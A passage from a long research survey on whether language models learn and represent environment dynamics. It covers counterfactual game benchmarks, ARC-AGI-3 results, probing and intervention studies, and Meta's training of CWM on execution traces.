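On two domains the model had not trained on, none of the 500 plans worked, even with the original names. Most of them still respected the requirements of each action, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So a model that scores zero may still have some grasp of what actions do, at least when the prompt explains them.

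### Familiar names with different rules

In 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues popularized another kind of test, the counterfactual task. The researchers took tasks that GPT-4 and other models of the time did well and changed one assumption. For instance, they asked for addition in base 9, or for the output of Python code in which list indices start at 1 instead of 0. The models did much worse, even though the researchers described the changed condition and asked easy questions to check that the models had understood it.

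The puzzle game *Baba Is You* suits such tests because its rules are blocks of text on the board. While the blocks WALL, IS and STOP stand in a row, walls stop the player. If the player pushes one of these blocks away, walls become passable. If the row reads WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls. *Baba is LLM* (2025) found that such rule changes remained hard for reasoning models.

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 45 levels whose rules fit the usual meaning of the words and 45 whose rules contradict it, for example by making lava safe. Some models chose each move directly, and others wrote a Python controller. In TheoryCoder, GPT-4o wrote and repaired a simulator, which an ordinary planner used to find the moves.

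| Player | Rules fit the words | Rules contradict the words | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2% | 13.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, controller | 71.1% | 31.1% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, controller | 68.9% | 31.1% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, controller | 62.2% | 53.3% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, simulator and planner | 62.2% | 53.3% | 86% |
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 86% |

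The human results help to distinguish a failure to understand the altered rules from the effect of a harder task. People presumably understood that lava was safe when the board said so, yet their success rate still fell by 14%. A similar drop in a model's success rate is therefore no sign of a special problem with altered rules. The GPT-4o simulators meet this standard, which fits the other evidence that models translate stated rules into code well. Once the altered rule is in the simulator, the usual meaning of "lava" has no effect on the planner.

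The Gemini and Claude controllers succeeded less than half as often, a drop that the extra difficulty people experienced can't explain. This may be because writing a controller requires working out the consequences of a strange rule as well as stating it. But the success of controllers from Qwen2.5, an older model, fell no more than people's did. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude and Gemini each solved 14 of the 45 contradictory levels, so something in the set-up, such as the controller format, may have limited all three.

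Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary language causes the problem. They measured the probability of a continuation that follows the rule minus the probability of one that follows the usual association. For Llama 3 70B, this difference was −0.18 when the prompt described the rule in English, worse than for the 8B version, and +0.29 when the prompt expressed the rule as code. The code prompt also contained an explicit transition function, so it may have helped because it spelled out the rule's effect, not because it was code.

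None of these scores shows why an attempt failed. Asking the model what stepping into the lava will do, before asking it to solve the level, would distinguish a mistake about the rule from trouble planning with it.

### ARC-AGI-3

Environments that researchers call new are often old ones with small changes. Curtis and colleagues modified five MiniGrid tasks and concluded that POMDP Coder generalizes to environments the model hadn't seen in training. But by their description, keys still open doors and lava still kills the agent in the modified tasks, so the model could have recalled most of the dynamics from training.

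*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI competitions, describes 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions, including undoing a move and clicking on a chosen cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no text or recognizable objects such as keys, and rely only on things most people understand without instruction, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two as too similar if both could be solved by one program half as long as two separate programs combined.

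Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It scores a level by comparing the number of actions a that the model used with the number h that a fairly good first-time player used:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level. Each level's weight is proportional to its number, so later levels count for more. A run stops when the model has used five times as many actions as the person.

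At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It may still have learned something. In a game with six levels, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, with three times as many actions as a person, would also score about 0.5%.

Scores then rose quickly. *Schema* lists the results up to September. For November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the Claude score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quotes the foundation's figures for OpenAI's model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

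| Model | Released | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup but 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the lower score can't be due to an inability to work out the games.

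In an early test by the foundation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around it after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the software. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the grids well enough and that the software's strategies didn't carry over to unfamiliar games. It therefore bars such software from its official ranking and excludes scores on the public games, where a program that replays human moves scores 100%.

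Contamination could explain part of the rise. Of the models that *Schema* lists with official scores, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were the first whose training data extended past the benchmark's launch. The official scores come from unpublished games, so the models can't have copied solutions from the internet, but developers could have trained them on the public games or on thousands of imitations. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, because it saw Gemini 3 Deep Think use their numbering of colours, which the prompt didn't mention. But newer models are also better in general, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

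### Programs for games without stated rules

The system that *Schema* introduces, also called Schema, requires a model to put its understanding of a game into code. The model writes a program P that computes

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ),

where oₜ is the current observation, aₜ the action and ôₜ₊₁ the predicted next observation. The variable z holds whatever the program has to remember, such as the countdown for a door that locks again after three steps. The model decides what z contains.

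Like WorldCoder, Schema can replay past transitions through the program to find wrong predictions. The model can also use the program to search for a plan, either to win or to reach a situation that would test an uncertain rule. As the plan is carried out, Schema compares every observation with the program's prediction and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch. In one game, the program predicted that a key-shaped symbol would stay orange after a move, but it turned blue. The model then added a rule for the cell that changes the symbol's colour.

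On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, results improved with every model:

| Model | In its usual coding tool | With Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 183 levels in 57% of the actions people needed. The training data of all three models ended in January or February 2026, before the benchmark's launch, so recall of published solutions probably doesn't explain the result. However, the public games are easier than the unpublished ones, and Schema's designers could look at the public ones while building the system.

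Further experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games tested what the program contributes. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when the model kept its theory in ordinary prose. Much of the ability to work out a game therefore doesn't depend on writing code. Without the planning tools, the score was 59.2%. On one level without these tools, the model's program had correctly predicted all 252 recorded transitions, but the model took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system. The low score alone would not have shown that the model had a good account of the dynamics but used it badly.

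The replay tool matters because a correction can break predictions that were already correct. Without the tool, one revision improved predictions for the current level but lowered agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%.

Two other benchmarks make it less likely that Schema only suits ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, came out in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. In one game, the player asks whether chosen strings satisfy a secret rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake, so remembering the earlier examples wouldn't be enough. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 without it, so the model could infer most of the hidden rules without Schema.

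MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, tests whether a rule carries over to new places. After about 2,600 actions, Astra learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it or it reaches ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, Astra reached an ice maze in a different room. It added the new layout to its program and found a 38-move route, and every prediction along the way was correct.

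### Rules that nobody stated

These results count strongly against the general claim that models only translate rules. Aguilar Martín based that conjecture on a chess rule that models left out of their programs, even though the test data contradicted those programs. ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench give models no written rules to translate, and the best models still produce programs or answers that remain correct in new situations. These models are inferring rules, even if the individual game mechanics are familiar. Sliding on ice appears in many video games, but the model had to discover that this game includes it, and a wrong guess would have produced wrong predictions.

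A narrower version of the claim still holds for rules that never appear in the data, such as what happens at the edge of the row in Block. An agent that chooses its own actions can look for such cases, but only if it treats its rules as possibly incomplete. The chess experiment included written rules that conflicted with the data, but none of the tests on unknown games did. A model that infers rules well from scratch might still follow written rules that are wrong.

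The successful systems acted, compared their predictions with the results and revised their theories, sometimes over thousands of steps. Their success shows that current models can learn the dynamics of a new environment, but not that they had represented those dynamics beforehand. A model that writes a reward function or a simulator once, from a short description, has no chance to learn this way.

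Efficient play leaves much of a game unexplored. AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more direct test of what an agent has learned. The agent first explores a small grid world with no reward or goal. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence of frames, plan towards a goal it didn't know about while exploring, or notice that a rule has changed. People did better than the three frontier models tested, all now at least a year old.

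## What probes and interventions find inside the models

Different internal processes can produce the same program, so behavioural tests can't establish what a model represents while it writes. Researchers therefore also study activations, mostly in small networks trained on a single task and less often in general language models.

### Reading a state from activations

Suppose a language model reads a list of DoorKey moves. After each move, a researcher records the activations as a vector h of, say, 1,024 numbers, makes the same move in MiniGrid and notes whether the door is open. A linear probe then estimates

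p(door open) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on some of the recordings, leaves the language model unchanged, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest.

High accuracy may mean that the model keeps track of the door's state, or that the activations hold only a record of the moves and the probe has learned to compute the state from it. Probes with extra layers can do this more easily than linear ones.

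In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, explain the idea using probes that read parts of speech. Researchers train a second probe to predict parts of speech that they assigned to words at random. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe can predict them only by memorizing them. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar control, retraining each probe on shuffled labels.

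Another control applies the probe to an untrained network with random weights. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict what an observer sees as two discs move. In most versions of this world, a probe with one hidden layer read the discs' positions and velocities from a random network almost as well as from the trained one. The observations already contained this information in a form the probe could use.

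A probe that passes these controls still can't meet the causal criterion, which requires an intervention. Researchers can steer the network by pushing h in the direction that changes the probe's answer, then check whether the output changes to match. They can also use activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Othello-GPT and edits that fail

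This approach became well known through Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move flips the opposing pieces it encloses, so the list doesn't show each piece's current colour. Probes could still read the colours from the model's activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe read one piece as the other colour, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

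Brodjian and colleagues repeated this experiment and then simplified the rules of the game. They scored each edit from −1 (the prediction still fits the old state) to +1 (it fits the edited state). The probe scores 0 if it does no better than a guess that ignores the network, and 1 if its reading is perfect.

| World | Linear probe's score | Score after an edit along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 |
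| Simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement rule, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 |
| Two moving discs | 0.872 | −0.10 |

The fourth row has the best probe result and the worst edit result. Without flipping, every game under the standard placement rule fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a piece's square determines its colour. A probe that detects which squares are occupied can therefore also predict the colour of every piece, even though the network never needs to represent colour separately.

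A failed edit doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. For the discs, Brodjian and colleagues also trained a small network to convert a true state into activations. Replacing the transformer's activations with this network's output raised the edit score to +0.59. They think this works because the output supplies a rough picture of the next observation, which the later layers then refine. They also think the transformer may never represent where the discs are in space.

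They explain the difference by arguing that prediction requires a network to represent two situations differently only if those situations lead to different future observations. When Brodjian and colleagues had the network compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint, those activations had to support predictions for every viewpoint. In a version with coarser observations, the edit score for a linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. A language model that writes code may likewise represent only as much of an environment's state as the next lines require.

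### A language model that writes programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard's study comes closest to the case of a model writing a controller. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an 8×8 grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five commands (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

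The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each run on five random grids. Each training example contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program, but none of the intermediate grids. A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained only to predict the next token of this text.

In the test, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its final one. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

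Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations, averaged over the layers, as it wrote each command. They also ran the unfinished program to get the robot's true state. They then used probes to predict three facts from the activations: the robot's position relative to its starting point, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

Training went through three phases. For the first half, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands. Probe scores were erratic and sometimes high, because a probe needs to learn very little when all the programs are alike. In the next quarter, the programs became varied, correctness rose to 25%, and the probes reached their lowest scores. In the last quarter, correctness rose to over 90%, and the probe scores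 rose too. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for 90% of the variance in correctness.

The activations might still have contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute those commands. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In one altered language, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swap meanings. In another, all five commands change; for example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the new states from the old activations. If the activations contained only the starting grids and a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, since only the interpretation of the list differs.

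| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Network with one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Network with two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents part of the original meaning. In the table, the two-layer probe reached 76% for a language that the model had never encountered, which shows how much a probe can do alone.

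Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the drop. First, four of the five commands turn the robot in the second altered language, compared with two in the original, so the robot's direction is harder to track. Second, the prompt includes the final grids. A correct program produces those grids under the original meanings but usually not under the altered ones, so if the activations merely stored the final grid, that would help only the original probe. The swapped version also has this second problem, and its drop was at most 5.9 points.

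Jin and Rinard also tested whether the activations predict states that the program hasn't reached yet. The two-layer probe scored 79.2% one command ahead and 77.3% two commands ahead. A baseline that knows the exact current state and assumes it won't change would score 83.9% and 75.6%. The probe read the current state correctly only 82.3% of the time, so it probably drew on some information about the future. Towards the end of a program, that information could again come from the final grids in the prompt.

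Recall of whole programs can't fully explain the results, because the training data contained no program shorter than six commands and the tests included programs as short as one. But the experiment changed the meaning of the commands without intervening on the activations, so it supports the representational criterion but doesn't test the causal one. In Brodjian and colleagues' Othello variants, probes that read the board almost perfectly sometimes gave no control over the output.

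### Step-by-step simulation and its alternatives

A network that represents a state might compute it by applying each action in turn, as a simulator does, or by a method that takes fewer steps.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied state tracking with a puzzle in which the network reads instructions for rearranging a row of objects and has to give their order after every instruction. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects.

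If each layer of the network applied one instruction, its 12 layers would reach only the 12th of the 100. But rearrangements can be grouped freely:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

One layer can combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, the next can combine those pairs into groups of four, and so on. After l layers, a position covers 2^l instructions, so seven layers are enough for 128. Computer scientists call this an associative scan.

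If the network works step by step, the share of positions where a probe can read the correct order should grow by a constant amount with each layer. If it uses a scan, the share should roughly double with each layer. Li and colleagues found the doubling pattern, and activation patching gave consistent results. They found no sign of step-by-step simulation in any of the networks, though they warn that these results don't prove that the networks carry out exactly the scan algorithm.

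Some networks first used a shortcut to narrow the possible answers. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even. A network can compute whether it is odd or even in a few layers, which halves the number of possible orders, from 120 to 60 with five objects. These networks then used a scan to choose among the remaining orders. They generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Even the order of the training data could determine which of the two methods a network learned.

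The grouping in a scan is valid for every sequence, so a scan isn't a heuristic in the sense of a rule that holds only in familiar cases. In principle it also works for DoorKey, where each action is a function on 496 states and functions can be grouped in the same way. But a network would have to represent the combined effect of several actions from any starting state, which is far more complicated than an order of five objects. It is unknown whether general models do this for an environment. A model that reasons in text can instead write down one state after another before it writes any code.

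*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to find the value of a variable in synthetic 17-line programs learned a mechanism that resembles a computer's memory. Interventions on the model's activations showed that it stores values in the vectors it keeps for each token, and that specialized components carry each value to where it is needed.

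Real programs are harder to follow. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that code often branches on values missing from the model's input, such as a random number or another program's reply. The model then has to keep a probability for each possible next state instead of computing a single one. The slippery key in MiniGrid would require this, because a model can't predict from the simulator's code which step the key will fall on.

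### Energy and mechanisms in general language models

Two studies looked for environment dynamics in general language models, in both cases while the model read data and not while it wrote code.

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave the open model Qwen3-14B the recorded positions of three masses joined by springs. The model predicted the next 32 steps, and its predictions improved as the record grew from 32 to 512 steps. The prompt never mentioned energy, but some activations correlated with the system's kinetic, potential and total energy, most strongly in the middle layers. The correlations were stronger with longer records and in larger models.

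The result for total energy could be due to chance. Total energy is constant within a recording, and the analysis used 20 recordings with successful forecasts, so it rests on only 20 different values. The best of 5,000 unrelated activations would typically correlate above 0.7 with 20 random values. Song and colleagues found much weaker correlations for random numbers of the same scale, but this rules out chance only if each random number also stayed constant throughout a recording. Kinetic and potential energy change at every step, so this problem affects them less.

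To see whether the model uses these activations, Song and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in each would affect the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more with energy also tended to have a larger effect. This wasn't generally true of activations that correlated with the position or velocity of the third mass. The calculation is a step towards the causal criterion, but they didn't edit any activations because it isn't clear how to edit them to represent more energy.

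*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B encodes what actions do. The model received a record in which each action occurred twice under controlled conditions, followed by a yes-or-no question about a direct effect or a delay. A linear probe on the last layer found substantial information about the mechanism. The probe was tested on six families of environments absent from its training data, so it is less likely to have memorized particular cases.

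### Equivalent states and the streets of Manhattan

A network that represents states should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state. In DoorKey, for example, an agent that turns left and then right returns to its starting state, so the same continuations are possible as before.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible after only one.

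These tests check sequences of many steps because checking one step at a time can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, with start and end points taken from real taxi rides. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes computed with noisy distances, and others from random walks. All of them proposed a legal next turn almost every time. The last column below shows how many trips were valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones.

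| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, disturbed distances | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows are strong evidence against relying on probes alone. Both networks' activations contained the current intersection, yet the networks rarely treated equivalent histories alike and failed after a few detours. The third row is harder to interpret because its network failed the compression test half the time but coped with detours, completing 97% of trips even when half the turns were random. The compression test counts a continuation as accepted if every turn in it has a probability above 1%, so a small difference in probability can count as a failure even if it hardly matters in practice.

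Similarly, an Othello network trained on championship games did badly on both tests, whereas one trained on random legal games did well. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games provide less evidence about the rules. Public code for an environment may have the same limitation if it mostly covers what competent agents do.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a network learns something new. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule the network learns reveals its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should be able to predict a planet's gravitational force from a few examples.

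A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. After further training on the true forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, it predicted the forces at the remaining positions poorly.

In a larger test, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions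 and velocities.

The Othello results are more mixed. In the inductive-bias test, which fine-tunes a transformer on a few random labels for boards, a pretrained transformer was no better than an untrained one at giving identical boards the same answer, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Much of its confusion was between boards with the same legal moves, which a model doesn't need to distinguish to predict the next legal move. But pretraining helped a great deal with new questions that depend on the board. When asked which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. It had therefore learned something useful about the board despite its poor score on the inductive-bias test.

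The paper also tests three general models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining times were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law, so this looks like another case of models not using a rule they know. However, five solar systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models are now old.

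Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the experiment. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. It learned only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

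What the new networks represented depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it was the force that the probe recovered almost perfectly (0.999).

The second result is less surprising than it may seem. For a planet at position rₜ and a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

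rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + (Δt)² F(rₜ),

where F is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something equivalent to F. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate forecasts. The ellipse is a correct description of an orbit, but it wouldn't help if someone changed the law of gravity. A network can therefore predict an environment very well without representing the rule that would be needed to predict it after a change.

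### Whether program state is reconstructed from text

Asperti and colleagues stress that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the patterns of reasoning in human texts but provides no explicit mechanism for tracking intermediate states. A transformer spreads its information about a state across the tokens of the text instead of storing it in a lasting structure. On this view, a model that seems to follow a program is reconstructing the state from textual regularities each time it writes a token.

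Intervention studies partly address whether the state a probe finds is in the network or only produced by the probe. In Othello-GPT and in the study of variable binding, researchers changed activations and the output changed accordingly, which would be hard to explain if the probe alone had produced the state. But a network that reconstructs a state can still represent it. An associative scan, for example, rebuilds the state from the list of moves, and the network can then use the result.

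Whether the reconstruction works on new sequences depends on which regularities it relies on. A scan uses one that holds for every sequence, so it also works for sequences absent from the training data. The networks trained on shortest routes apparently relied on regularities of efficient trips, which don't hold when a trip includes a detour. Networks that rely on either kind can do well at their training task, so a language model's ability to write working code doesn't show which kind it uses for an environment.

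### An experiment on simulator and reward code

No published study appears to have examined the internals of a general language model while it writes a reward function or a simulator. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* comes close. It collects activations from five layers while coding agents edit software, and trains probes to predict properties of the program, but not of the environment in which the program will run.

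Two versions of DoorKey would suit such an experiment, one where the door stays open and one where it locks again after three steps. An open model would receive recordings from one version and write a simulator. The prompt wouldn't state the rule, because a probe could then succeed by detecting the words "locks again". Researchers would record the model's activations just before it writes the code for toggling the door, then train a probe on them to predict whether the door will still be open four steps after it opens. They would test the probe on new layouts and new object names, and compare it with probes trained on shuffled labels, on a network with random weights and on the text of the prompt alone.

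Next, they would copy the activations from a run with the relocking door into a run with the ordinary one and see whether the model now writes a countdown. Li and colleagues' measure fits this case. Let D be the log-probability of the code with a countdown minus that of the code without one. The effect of the patch is

(D_patched − D_ordinary) / (D_relocking − D_ordinary),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as though it had seen the relocking door.

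A score near 1 could still mean that the patch carried over only a plan to type the word `timer`. To test this, researchers could insert the same activations while the model writes a controller or answers a question about the door in English. If the activations represent the door's behaviour, the controller should go through the door sooner and the answer should mention that the door locks. Neither change should appear if the activations represent only a plan for the simulator's code.

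Reward code would allow a stricter test, because a reward function need not contain the rule. In the grid with a goal behind a wall, opening a gap in the wall would shorten the path from cell A to the goal without changing the straight-line distance. A probe could test whether the model's activations track the path length or only the straight-line distance as it writes a shaping reward. If the model uses that representation when it writes the code, editing the represented path length should change which cells the reward favours.

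## How training data changes what the models learn

Transformers trained to give directions through Manhattan coped with detours if their training data was random walks, but not if it was shortest routes. So what a network learns about its environment can depend heavily on its training examples. More public code may not be enough for models that write task code, which may also need records of what happens when code runs or an agent acts.

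### Code, traces, rollouts and interactions

DoorKey could supply at least four kinds of training data:

| Training data | Example | How the effects of actions appear |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text of `simulate()` | As rules, with no computed results |
| Execution traces | The value of every variable after each line of `simulate()` | As changes in the program's variables |
| Simulator rollouts | A sequence of states and actions from `simulate()` | As next states, which are right if the simulator is |
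| An agent's interactions | The agent's actions and what it observed after each one | As observations from the environment itself |

Training on traces and rollouts changes the training loss, though it adds no facts about the environment, because the source code of a deterministic simulator already determines them all. A model trained on source code alone has to predict that the line `n.door = "open"` comes after a certain condition. If traces are added, it also has to predict when `n.door` will have that value. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) makes the same argument about the line `x = foo(y)`, whose syntax a model can learn without learning what values `x` can take or which branches `foo` runs. It addresses this gap with 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces, collected by running programs in 14 languages.

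Interactions can go further and add facts that no program contains, such as how far a particular robot slips on a particular floor.

### How Meta trained its CWM

The largest published attempt to train on such data is probably Meta's CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from September 2025. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team describes it in *CWM* (2025). A small function for the door that locks again after three steps can illustrate the trace format:

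```python
def door(steps):
    timer = 3 - steps
    if timer > 0:
        return "open"
    return "locked"
```

The trace of `door(2)` alternates between the program's local variables, which Meta's researchers call observations, and the lines that run, which they call actions:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| `steps` is 2 | `timer = 3 - steps` |
| `steps` is unchanged, `timer` is 1 | `if timer > 0:` |
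| Both are unchanged | `return "open"` |

The model receives the source code and learns to predict both columns, so it has to work out which line comes next and what that line does. The format leaves out global variables and effects outside the program, such as a change to a file.

These are the dynamics of the program itself, not of an environment such as DoorKey. In DoorKey, the agent also chooses its actions, whereas the program determines which line runs next. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) are slightly closer to the DoorKey case, because a user can choose to step into a function or run to a breakpoint, and the model predicts the state that follows.

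Meta's researchers traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with solutions to contest problems and the tests of real software projects. They also had another language model rewrite 75 million function traces as English explanations.

The second source of data was an agent that tried to fix bugs in real projects by editing files and running commands. Slightly more than half of its tasks came from real bug reports. For the rest, a script broke working code, for example by swapping two variables. The agent's attempts produced three million records of interaction. The researchers kept the failed attempts and trained CWM to predict the computer's responses as well as the agent's actions. Failed attempts show what happens after actions that a competent programmer would avoid, just as a record of clumsy play in DoorKey would show what happens when the agent toggles the door with empty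 hands.

Both kinds of data entered in the second of four stages:

1. In pre-training, the model learned from 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code.
2. In mid-training, it learned from another 5 trillion tokens. Data specific to the project, chiefly traces and interactions, made up 30% of the mixture. General code made up 40%, and the remaining 30% repeated the first stage's mixture so that the model would keep its earlier abilities.
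3. In fine-tuning, it learned from 100 billion tokens of instructions, worked reasoning and earlier data.
4. In reinforcement learning, it practised contest problems, mathematics and software repair, with rewards for answers that passed a check.

### What each kind of data improved

Researchers often measure how well a model predicts execution with CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark of 800 short Python functions. In one version, the model sees a function and an input and has to give the exact output, such as `"open"` for `door(2)`. In the other, it sees the function and an output and has to find an input that produces it. For `"locked"`, any number from 3 upwards is correct.

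Meta's researchers tested the data on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They pre-trained every model on the same 6 trillion tokens, then trained each on 1 trillion tokens of a different data mixture. The last column gives the share of the 500 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified that each model fixed after further fine-tuning.

| Data added in mid-training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | Issues fixed |
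|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and interactions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Each kind of training data mostly improved the task it resembled. Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but did not improve software repair. Adding interactions raised repair by 3.7 points, or about 18 more issues out of 500, a gain small enough that luck could explain much of it. No model was trained on interactions without traces, so it is unclear whether the traces helped the model benefit from the interactions.

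CRUXEval has since become less useful for comparing strong models. GPT-4 scored 82% in 2024, and the full-sized CWM reached 94.3% in 2025 by reasoning in ordinary language. When CWM wrote out a trace instead, it scored 87.7% but used less than half as many tokens.

Reasoning can also make up for missing trace data. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wasn't trained on Meta's traces, but it and Meta's similarly sized CWM both scored about 94% at predicting whether programs would finish when they could reason first. The test had 230 programs, half of which never stop.

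### The errors of trace-trained models

*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025), earlier work at Meta, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces of about 300,000 Python functions. One version, which predicts the program's state one line at a time, got 96.3% of individual states right. It took an average of 8.3 lines per CRUXEval function, so if errors were independent, it would get 0.963^8.3, or about 73%, of the functions right. It got 73.3%. Another version, which keeps a running list of the variables that changed, reached 79.7%. Training on inputs and final outputs alone gave 49.3%.

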